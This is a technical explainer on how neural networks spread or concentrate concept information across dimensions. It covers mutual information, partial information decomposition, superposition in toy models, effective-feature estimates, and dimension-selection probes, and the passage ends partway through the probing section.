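# Entangled and Concentrated Information in Neural Network Representations, and What Concentration Does for Interpretability

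## What it means for information to be spread across dimensions

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. The list that a layer produces for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, and each number in it is an activation. People choose how long the lists are, but training determines what the numbers stand for by automatically adjusting the network until its outputs are good enough. The resulting lists seldom have one number for colour and another for shape.

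Anyone who wants to read a concept (a property of the input that people can label) from these numbers therefore has to know which ones to look at. A diagram in Europhysics News shows the two extremes for a set of images that differ in colour, size and shape. In a disentangled representation, each number varies with one of these properties, while in an entangled one, each number depends on all three, so a reader needs several numbers to recover any one property.

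### Dimensions, directions and a worked example

A representation with d numbers is a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each number. When the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, such as replacing negative values with zero, researchers call the coordinate a neuron. A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and measuring a representation along a direction means computing that sum. A subspace is the set of all points that combinations of a few chosen directions can reach, like a flat two-dimensional sheet through the centre of a room. A basis is a set of directions just large enough to describe every point. The dimensions themselves form one basis. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) describes each neuron as a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else,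 so these vectors are all at right angles to each other. Infinitely many other bases describe the same space equally well.

Take two yes/no concepts, a and b: say, whether a noun is plural and whether a sentence is in the past tense. Each has the value +1 for yes and −1 for no, both values are equally common, and neither concept predicts the other. The plain code stores them as the pair (a, b). The rotated code turns the axes by 45 degrees and stores u = (a+b)/√2 and v = (a−b)/√2. (Strictly, the formula also flips one axis, which changes nothing below.)

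| a | b | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | √2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −√2 |
| −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

The four points form the same square in both codes, and no information is lost, because (u+v)/√2 gives back a and (u−v)/√2 gives back b. You can see the difference only by looking at one dimension at a time.

Mutual information puts a figure on it. The entropy of a variable x, written H(x), measures uncertainty about x in bits, and a yes/no question with equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between x and y is the uncertainty about x that goes away, on average, when someone learns y:

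I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x | y)

In the plain code, the first dimension carries 1 bit about a and 0 bits about b. In the rotated code, u is √2 or −√2 for half of the inputs, which determines a. For the other half, u is 0 and a is as uncertain as before. The average remaining uncertainty is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ bit, so I(a; u) = ½ bit. The same calculation shows that each dimension of the rotated code carries ½ bit about each concept, although both codes hold 2 bits in total.

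In practice, researchers more often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a representation. A linear probe predicts from a single weighted sum of the dimensions. Given both dimensions, it predicts a perfectly from either code, so its accuracy doesn't distinguish the two codes. Given u alone, no probe can exceed 75% accuracy, because it can only guess on half of the inputs. Even perfect accuracy doesn't prove that the network has a feature for the concept. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, considers a network with one neuron for each pairing of a colour with a shape. A linear probe for "red" would succeed there by adding up all the red neurons, although it is hard to argue that the network has a feature for red.

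Olah calls rotation a trivial way for a representation to be distributed, since it leaves the geometry unchanged. Rotation can still affect what the network can compute next, because a neuron's nonlinearity acts on the axes. The LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives an example. A natural way for a layer of neurons to multiply x by y is to approximate (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. Its neurons then respond to x+y and x−y, so a researcher who varies x and y one at a time finds neurons that seem to mix two things. The essay concedes that x+y and x−y could equally well be considered the natural features here.

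In the worked example, let a third concept be whether a and b agree. Neither dimension of the plain code alone carries any information about it. In the rotated code, either dimension alone determines it, because u is 0 exactly when a and b differ and v is 0 exactly when they agree. The same rotation that spreads out information about a and b therefore concentrates information about their agreement. Describing a code as concentrated requires specifying the concept, since the code may spread out information about another.

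Mutual information can be misleading when activations can take any value. For example, the single number a + 0.001b holds both concepts in full, even though the slightest noise would wipe out b. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* that a network almost always sends different inputs to different activations, so the true mutual information between a layer and the label equals the label's full entropy, whatever the layer does with it. With continuous variables, it can even be infinite. They avoided this by training networks whose activations could take only four or eight levels. Other researchers add noise, or measure only the information that a simple probe can extract. Any figure for how much information a dimension carries depends on a choice like these.

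### Forms of entanglement

Rotation is the mildest form, because another rotation undoes it. A code can also put several concepts into one dimension. The single number 2a + b takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, one for each combination of a and b, so it carries a full bit about each. Its sign gives a, but no single threshold gives b, because b alternates along the line. The best threshold is right on three inputs in four. Researchers call a dimension polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts. Superposition, which stores more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions, also produces polysemantic dimensions, and the LessWrong essay stresses that no rotation can then give every feature its own axis.

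Information can also be stored in several places at once. The code (a, a, b) has two copies of a. A reader needs only one copy, so the redundancy does no harm, but an experimenter who changes one copy leaves the other intact. Copies can be harder to spot than this. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, point to representations that contain both a clean set of dimensions and a rotated copy of it, as in (a, b, u, v). Someone who compares dimensions one by one finds a full bit about a in the first and only half a bit in each of the last two, and may conclude that information about a is almost exclusive to the first dimension, although u and v together duplicate it completely.

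Synergy is the opposite case, in which the information exists only in the combination of dimensions. For example, if r is a coin toss with the values +1 and −1, a representation can store a as the pair (r, a·r). The second number is as random as the first, so each alone carries 0 bits about a. Together they carry 1 bit, because their product is a. This is the exclusive-or function, whose output depends on whether its two inputs differ. Ehrlich and colleagues compare such a pair to an encrypted text and its key. No linear probe classifies all four possible pairs correctly, but linear probes can read other forms of synergistic information. Tokui and Sato build a milder version by adding heavy noise to one set of dimensions and storing the noise in another, so that subtracting it recovers the original.

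These forms respond differently to the loss of a dimension. Deleting one dimension of the plain code removes one concept and leaves the other intact, while deleting one from the rotated code loses half a bit about each. A duplicated concept survives the loss of one copy, but the encrypted pair loses everything if either half is deleted. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a similar general trade-off, in which redundancy adds robustness, while synergy stores more information in the same number of parts but is fragile.

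### Splitting information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Ordinary mutual information cannot separate synergy from redundancy. The information two dimensions carry jointly, minus the sum of what each carries alone, equals synergy minus redundancy. A result of zero may therefore mean that neither is present, or that both are present in equal amounts and cancel out.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a finer accounting, which goes by the name of partial information decomposition. For a concept a and two sources u and v it posits four parts, none of them negative:

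I(a; u, v) = redundant + unique to u + unique to v + synergistic

I(a; u) = redundant + unique to u

I(a; v) = redundant + unique to v

The clear cases give the expected results. In the plain code, the whole bit about a is unique to the first dimension. With two copies of a, the bit is redundant, and with exclusive-or, it is synergistic. But in general, three equations don't determine four unknowns, so we have to define one of the parts before we can solve for the others.

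In the rotated code, the split between redundant, unique and synergistic information depends heavily on that definition. Each dimension carries ½ bit about a and the pair carries 1 bit, so redundancy and synergy must be equal, but the equations allow any common value from 0 to ½ bit. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking, for each value of the concept, the least information that any source gives about it, and then averaging. Both u and v give ½ bit about a = +1 and ½ bit about a = −1, so the redundancy is ½ bit, the synergy is ½ bit and nothing is unique. The opposite answer can also reasonably be defended. On any one input, exactly one of the two numbers is non-zero, and that number alone determines a, while the other gives no information about it. On this view u and v never repeat each other, and each seems to have ½ bit of its own, which the averaging hides.

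Researchers still haven't agreed on a definition. According to Riedl and Rosas, the rival proposals often agree in practice, but some of the properties their designers want contradict one another, so a researcher has to choose a definition based on the data and the problem. Tokui and Sato avoid this choice by computing upper and lower limits that hold under every definition. They measure one dimension against all the others grouped as a block, which keeps the number of parts at four. These limits don't help with the rotated code, because they allow each part to be anywhere from 0 to ½ bit.

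The limits were more informative on trained models. Tokui and Sato examined variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers, or latents, and rebuild it from them. They used two sets of artificial images with complete records of the factors, the properties used to generate each image. On the simpler set, of small black-and-white shapes, a variant named β-TCVAE encoded position and scale in their own latents but encoded orientation synergistically. They suggest this is because each shape's zero-degree position was chosen arbitrarily, so an angle means little without the shape. Another variant, FactorVAE, tended to store factors redundantly across several latents. Models with similar disentanglement scores could therefore be entangled in different ways and may need different remedies.

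With more than two sources the parts multiply, because a piece of information may be available, say, either from the third dimension alone or from the first two together. Ehrlich and colleagues give the count as 7,579 parts for five sources and over 7.8 million for six, so a full decomposition of a realistic layer is out of reach. Their own summary asks how many neurons one must observe at once, on average, to get at a piece of information. They assign each part the smallest number of neurons that yields it and average these numbers, weighted by the size of the parts. The result is 1 when single neurons suffice for everything. It is 1.67 when four on/off neurons spell out sixteen classes in binary, and 1.89 for an exclusive-or of two neurons, close to the maximum of 2. (The rotated code would score 1.5 for a under Williams and Beer's definition, and 1 on the input-by-input reading.)

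In small networks that classified handwritten digits, Ehrlich and colleagues found that this average fell during training and from each hidden layer to the next. It fell close to 1 in the last layers of a network for colour photographs. This suggests training can concentrate information about the label even when it isn't designed to. But the evidence comes from layers of five neurons with coarse activations, and a related measure did not fall steadily from layer to layer in the same digit networks.

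In large language models, researchers have so far applied the method to components larger than single dimensions. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports measurements on attention heads, the components that move information between words. According to Riedl and Rosas's summary, pairs of heads interact mostly synergistically in the middle layers and mostly redundantly in the early and late layers, a pattern that is absent before training. Removing the synergistic heads hurt performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. The method reduces each head to a single number per word and considers only pairs. It also defines redundancy as the smaller of the two sources' information, so the less informative source can never have unique information. The findings therefore show broadly how components cooperate, but little about where any one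 concept is located.

### Three meanings of "fewer dimensions"

People who call a representation concentrated, sparse or disentangled may mean any of three counts: how many dimensions are needed to read one concept, how many concepts one dimension carries, and how many dimensions are active (non-zero) for one input. The codes above already show that these counts can vary separately. The last row of the table adds a code with four detectors, each equal to 1 for one combination of a and b and 0 otherwise.

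| Code | Dimensions needed to settle a | Concepts (of a and b) in the first dimension | Non-zero dimensions per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (u, v) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (2a + b) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (a, a, b) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| four detectors | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The plain code does best on the first two counts and worse than the rotated code on the third. The single number 2a + b needs only one dimension per concept because it stores both concepts in the same dimension. In the duplicated code, an experimenter can read a from one dimension but has to change two to erase it.

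Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a longer code, target the last count directly and the other two only indirectly. Ehrlich and colleagues make the same distinction between the spread of activity, or how many neurons are active at a given moment, and the spread of information, or how many neurons it takes to tell one class from another. A common measure of activity also includes neurons unrelated to the concept.

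The four detectors do poorly in the middle column because a and b were chosen as the concepts. If the combinations of a and b were the concepts instead, each detector would represent exactly one. The rotated code uses the same scheme but puts each pair of opposite combinations at the two ends of one axis.

### Local and distributed codes

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a representation local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many elements stands for each entity, and each element takes part in many patterns. They granted that local codes are easier to understand but argued that they are wasteful. If each unit covers its own small zone of a k-dimensional space, the accuracy with which the units locate a point grows only with the kth root of their number. If the zones are large and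 overlap, accuracy grows in proportion to the number of units and to the zones' radius to the power k−1, so doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 32 times as accurate. This gain holds only when few points need encoding at once. Distributed codes are also harder to interpret. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* collects statements from several authors that nobody can interpret a unit in a distributed code without knowing the state of the others, which is the same problem as trying to work out a from u = 0.

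Neuroscientists had the same argument about the brain. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the term "grandmother cell", for a neuron that responds to one complex thing such as one's grandmother, to a joke in a 1969 lecture by Jerome Lettvin. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had proposed a related idea, "gnostic units", at about the same time. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) lists Barlow and Bowers among the defenders of such cells and Plaut, McClelland and Quian Quiroga among the opponents. The most famous candidates came from Quian Quiroga's own recordings of human neurons that fired for pictures of Jennifer Aniston. But Barwich notes that such cells also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in a television series, which fits small, overlapping groups of cells better than one cell per person. In an artificial network, researchers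 can present every possible input and count the units that respond selectively. Gale, Martin and Bowers did so for *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018), using small networks that sorted artificial patterns into ten classes. They looked for purely local hidden units, whose activations for one class never overlapped with those for the rest, and usually found that these made up between 0 and 10% of the layer. When they switched off 90% of the units at random during training, the average count rose from about 18 to about 74.

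## Why trained networks store several features in the same dimensions

Training doesn't select for dimensions that are easy to read. A feature (a property that the network itself represents) gets its own dimension only if that lowers the network's error, and often it doesn't. In some layers, the rest of the network works equally well whichever way the features point. A network can also have more useful features than dimensions, so some have to overlap.

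### Layers without preferred axes

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture makes its directions special. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model, have no privileged basis. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read the embeddings by M⁻¹, changes the mixture each dimension holds but not the model's output, because the two changes cancel. Both versions have the same error, so reducing the error can't favour either. Since training starts from random numbers, features would line up with the axes only by coincidence. According to the paper, a transformer's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, also has no privileged basis.

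An activation function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, breaks this symmetry. In the earlier two-concept example, the plain code represents the point a = +1, b = −1 as (1, −1), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0). The rotated code represents the same point as (0, √2), which the ReLU doesn't change. When a feature has its own neuron, the ReLU can filter it without disturbing the others.

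A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons during training, but other pressures can outweigh this one. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, match clean features such as curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model, and only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

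### Two features in one dimension

Superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network has a single number h to store them in. It can store h = f₁ − f₂ and read the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only one feature is active, h is 1 for f₁ or −1 for f₂, and both readings are right. The scheme fails only when both features are active, because h is then 0 and so are both readings.

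Both features are active with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². A network that stores f₁ perfectly and always outputs 0 for f₂ has an expected squared error of p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. If the network outputs the average of f₂ instead of 0, the threshold drops to one third. For features that are active 5% of the time, sharing cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

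This depends on the ReLU. The best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout explains a share that approaches 100% as the features become rarer. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the representation encodes almost completely.

In d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly perpendicular, within a fixed tolerance, can grow exponentially with d.

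### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements without help. They generated artificial inputs x with n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n features into d dimensions and tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures it along each of these directions in turn. Before the bias b and the ReLU, the reading for feature i is

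‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ, summed over all other features j

The sum is interference: whatever other active features add to the reading because their directions overlap with Wᵢ. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were always active, the trained network represented the five most important ones in a dimension each and left out the rest. As features became rarer, more of them appeared in the weight matrix W. The less important ones were the first to share dimensions, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and eventually every feature overlapped with others. A version of the network without the ReLU represented only the five most important features at every level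 of sparsity.

The loss explains the difference. Without the ReLU, it behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

The first term falls when the network represents more features, and the second rises with every overlap, positive or negative. Elhage and colleagues note that, under this formula, storing more than d features never gives a lower total than storing d.

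With the ReLU, the loss splits into parts according to how many features are active at once. Writing p for 1 − S, the chance that a feature is active:

L = Sⁿ L₀ + p Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p² Sⁿ⁻² L₂ + …

When p is small, inputs with no active feature or just one dominate. For a single feature with the value 1, the loss is

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The ReLU sets negative overlaps to zero, so they no longer add error. A negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. The remaining error arises when several features are active together, which rarely happens when features are sparse.

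The switch to superposition is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying feature sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. Depending on these settings, the trained networks stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp and resembled those the researchers calculated by comparing the loss of each arrangement.

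Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, compared the toy model with the best code that information theory allows. They calculated that such a code needs about 1 − S dimensions per feature, where S is the fraction of the time a feature is absent, so a feature absent 90% of the time needs about a tenth of a dimension. The trained networks came close to this, except over certain ranges of sparsity where they kept the same arrangement.

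### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues plotted the directions that a network with two dimensions learned for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features, whose directions formed two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

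In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Two directions of length 1 overlap by the cosine of the angle between them, so each feature overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. The table shows the readings when some features are 1 and the others are 0. The last column uses a bias of −0.31, just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours.

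| Active features | Readings for features 1 to 5 | After the bias and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the ReLU removes the two negative readings and the bias removes the two small positive ones. The bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. Making every direction about 1.2 times as long and setting the bias to −0.45 brings the correct reading back to 1, but weaker activations still come out too low. An activation of 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 comes out as 0. Trained networks made a milder version of this trade-off, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

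In the last row, features 1 and 3 nearly cancel each other, and the network outputs feature 2, which is absent. Sparsity makes this kind of error rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one, and only about 2% have two or more. In half of the possible pairs, the two features are neighbours, as in the second row. If all five features were always active at equal strength, their directions would cancel and h would be zero.

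To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1. In the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² = 2.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2.5, or 2/5, and the five dimensionalities add up to 2. According to Shi and colleagues, this total never exceeds the number of dimensions.

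Interference between features has a lower limit. For five directions of length 1 in a plane, the squared overlaps between different directions must total at least 7.5, counting each pair twice. The pentagon reaches this minimum, and 87% of its total comes from negative overlaps, whose interference the ReLU removes when only one feature is active.

Networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions arranged features in a few such shapes, often several at once in perpendicular parts of the space.

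| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Elhage and colleagues suspect that these neat shapes are at least partly specific to the toy model. Making one feature of the pentagon more common pushed the others away from it. When that feature was instead about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model did not represent it, and the other four formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

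### When sharing pays

Which features share a dimension depends on how they occur together. In the toy model, training placed features that never occurred together in opposite directions, where they can't interfere. Features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise lay side by side. When there was even less room, the network merged two such features a and b into (a + b)/√2 and dropped (a − b)/√2. These are the two axes of the rotated code, but the network kept only the first, so it lost the difference between a and b.

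Whether features should share dimensions also depends on how their values are distributed. Shi and colleagues describe a related model in which sharing is optimal only for features with a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A feature that equals +1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and 0 otherwise, has a kurtosis of 1/p, which exceeds 3 when the feature is active less than a third of the time.

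The evidence for sharing is more mixed when networks also have to compute with their features. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. The first network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which seemed to show that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. A follow-up found that the advantage came from a side effect of the set-up, which mixed the target outputs together. Once researchers removed the mixing, training with squared error produced a network that computed half of the features and ignored the others. Training with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, did lead to sharing, with each feature using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron contributing to 10 to 12 features. In this task, having fewer neurons than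 features was therefore not enough to produce sharing, and the choice of loss determined whether it occurred.

### Theorems about the toy model

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove how much superposition can help in a near-copy of the toy model, with equally important features, no bias and an odd power such as t³ in place of the ReLU. They measure how far the best choice of W can reduce the squared error below that of a network that always outputs zero. Without either overlaps or a nonlinearity, the reduction is of order pd, where d is again the number of dimensions. With both overlaps and the cube, it can reach order pd³, provided that there are more than d³ features and each is active with a probability below about 1/d³. Ignoring constant factors, ten dimensions can then reduce the error as much as a thousand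 would without overlaps.

For more common features, their upper and lower bounds don't match, so the best possible gain is unknown. Their proof also relies on an intricate set of directions built from finite fields, and they doubt that ordinary training finds anything so structured. The theorem shows that superposition can produce enormous gains, but it doesn't predict what a trained network will look like.

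In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) keep the original formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), but restrict features to the values 0 and 1. They ask when the non-zero outputs match the active features exactly. If the directions are well spread and features switch on at random, the outputs almost always match as long as the number of active features is small compared with d/log n. Guaranteeing a match for every possible combination allows only about √d active features.

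One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7. Their formula guarantees success for any three active features, but in the case they plot, the network also identifies all six active features. For the pentagon, the same formula guarantees success for only one active feature at a time, as the last row of the earlier table suggests.

The proofs also explain the negative bias. With directions of length 1, the reading is 1 plus interference for an active feature and interference alone for an inactive one. A bias of about minus one half puts the cut-off midway between the two. No reader can distinguish two allowed inputs that produce the same h. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example in which red, green and blue are the three directions of a triangle, and a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point. Allowing at most two of the three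 primaries at once removes the ambiguity but excludes salmon and white.

Shi and colleagues cite a result that a single linear map can recover any k active features to a fixed accuracy only if the number of dimensions grows almost as fast as k². Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of h can work with fewer dimensions, roughly in proportion to k. In both cases, the number of dimensions needed depends on the total number of features only through its logarithm.

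### Estimating effective features in real networks

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers can't count the columns of W. One indirect argument uses the way loss changes with network width. A toy model with strong superposition predicts that loss is inversely proportional to width, which is an exponent of 1. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for openly available language models, but they caution that the match doesn't show that interference causes the loss.

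Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features directly. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and add up how strongly each latent in its longer code activates over many inputs. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the total, the number of effective features F is

F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 70% of the activity and three have 10% each, F drops to about 2.6, because rare and weak latents count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives ψ, the effective number of features per neuron. Bereska and colleagues treat ψ above 1 as superposition.

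To check the measure, the researchers trained 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into 5 neurons. The estimates from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated from the models' known weights. The researchers also tested networks that reversed or sorted short sequences, which used about 12 and 10 effective features respectively. When they compressed these networks below that number of dimensions, performance collapsed and ψ never went above 1. This matches the theory, which predicts little superposition here because these tasks need most of their features on most inputs.

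In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the number of effective features peaked in an early layer. The paper's text gives a peak of about 5,600, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. The lower figure would then be about 11 features per neuron. Either would mean heavy superposition, but Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks measured in the same way over trusting absolute numbers. The count depends on the size and settings of the autoencoder. When they penalised activity too weakly, the count kept growing with the size of the code, because the autoencoder split single features into several latents.

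Elhage and colleagues suggested that interference makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. If so, training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this in image classifiers and found changes in both directions. On tasks with two classes, this training as much as doubled the number of effective features. On tasks with ten classes, it cut the number by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. Within a wide ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in late layers grew up to fourfold. Robustness can therefore increase along with superposition, which rules out the simple version of the hypothesis. The experiments don't settle whether superposition contributes to vulnerability in some networks.

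### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several features. Polysemanticity can have other causes, though, so a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that the layer has more features than neurons.

The simplest case is a rotated code, which mixes features even when there are enough dimensions for all of them. Sparsity makes this mixing more likely because two features on one neuron interfere only when both are active, so separating rare features improves the training loss very little. Shi and colleagues describe one way this happens by chance in networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights tie several features to the same neuron, and a penalty on activity, or noise, then keeps them there. The computation itself may also need mixtures of features, as in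 the earlier example of multiplying x by y.

Other explanations don't assume that each feature is a direction. A network could use a nonlinear code, as in the earlier example where a concept can be read only from the product of two numbers. It could also memorise inputs by numbering them. Ten on/off neurons can assign a different binary number to each of 1,024 inputs, and each neuron would then respond to half of the inputs, even if those inputs had nothing in common. Ordinary training probably doesn't produce the extreme versions of these codes that appear in mathematical proofs, but a network that has to memorise a lot of arbitrary data could conceivably learn something similar.

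A neuron may also seem polysemantic because the researcher doesn't know the concept it represents. For example, a neuron that tracks the entropy of a gas would respond both when the gas gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. A researcher who had never studied thermodynamics might well conclude that the neuron represents two unrelated features.

Noise during training is another cause. Dropout, a common training method, switches off a random fraction of the neurons at each step. Marshall and Kirchner calculate that a code with no redundancy loses the same fraction of its remaining information at each layer, so with 20% dropout about a third is left after five layers. A code that spreads each feature over several neurons can correct the errors and carry 80% of the layer's normal capacity through every layer. Training under noise therefore favours polysemantic neurons even when the network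 has plenty of dimensions.

Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half in small networks, with the sharpest drops in the narrowest ones. They suggest that the extra copies of features stored under dropout take up space, so the network stores fewer distinct features. If they are right, dropout makes neurons more polysemantic but weakens superposition.

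Labelling neurons can't distinguish these cases. Shi and colleagues use the term superposition only when the features' directions overlap and a single decoder can read every feature back to a stated accuracy. To show that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, researchers must also count the features they can recover and compare the count with the layer's width.

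## Finding how few dimensions predict a concept

Researchers use dimension selection to find where a layer represents a particular concept, which a count of the layer's features doesn't show. They choose a number k, search for the k dimensions from which a probe predicts the concept best, and repeat the search for other values of k. They then plot the information recovered against k to see how concentrated the concept is. If the curve rises steeply and flattens early, a few dimensions are enough to predict the concept, whereas a slow climb means the information is spread over many.

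Of the small codes used earlier, the plain code gives the full 1 bit about a at k = 1, the rotated code gives ½ bit, and the encrypted pair (r, a·r), where r is a coin toss, gives 0 bits. The last two need k = 2 to reach 1 bit.

### The cost of searching

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, score a set C of dimensions by how well a probe does when it has only those dimensions to work with:

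score(C) = Σ log p(v | h_C), summed over words held back from training

Here v is a word's true value for the concept, such as past or present tense, and h_C is the part of the word's representation that lies in C. The score is high when the probe gives the true values high probabilities.

Each representation in BERT, an early transformer language model, has 768 dimensions, which form 294,528 pairs, about 75 million sets of three and roughly 10⁷⁹ sets of fifty. Nobody can try them all, so the usual shortcut is a greedy search, which starts with the best single dimension and keeps adding whichever one helps most. Even this is slow with ordinary probes, because each candidate set needs a newly trained probe. Choosing the first dimension takes 768 probes, the second takes 767, and choosing 50 takes 37,175 in total for a single concept, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues round up to 38,400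 (768 × 50).

A greedy search can also miss good sets of dimensions. If the encrypted pair is part of a longer representation, the search can pass over both halves because neither improves the prediction on its own.

### A probe that needs training only once

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid the retraining with a probe based on the multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. For each value v of the concept, the probe assumes that the representations of words with that value follow a Gaussian. Training estimates its mean μᵥ, which has one entry per dimension, and its covariance matrix Σᵥ, which records how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. Bayes' rule turns these into a prediction:

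p(v | h) ∝ p(v) · N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ)

N is the Gaussian density, p(v) is how common the value is, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Any subset of a Gaussian's dimensions also follows a Gaussian, whose parameters are already in the full mean and covariance. To get a probe for dimensions 3 and 7, the researchers keep the third and seventh entries of μᵥ and the four entries of Σᵥ where rows 3 and 7 cross columns 3 and 7. The search still compares tens of thousands of sets, but each comparison is now a quick calculation.

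Each value has its own covariance, so the probe can also draw curved boundaries. It could predict a from both halves of the encrypted pair, given a little noise, because the two numbers rise and fall together when a is +1 and move in opposite directions when a is −1.

The probe's predictions give an estimate of mutual information:

I(v; h_C) ≥ H(v) − average of −log₂ p(v | h_C) over the held-out words

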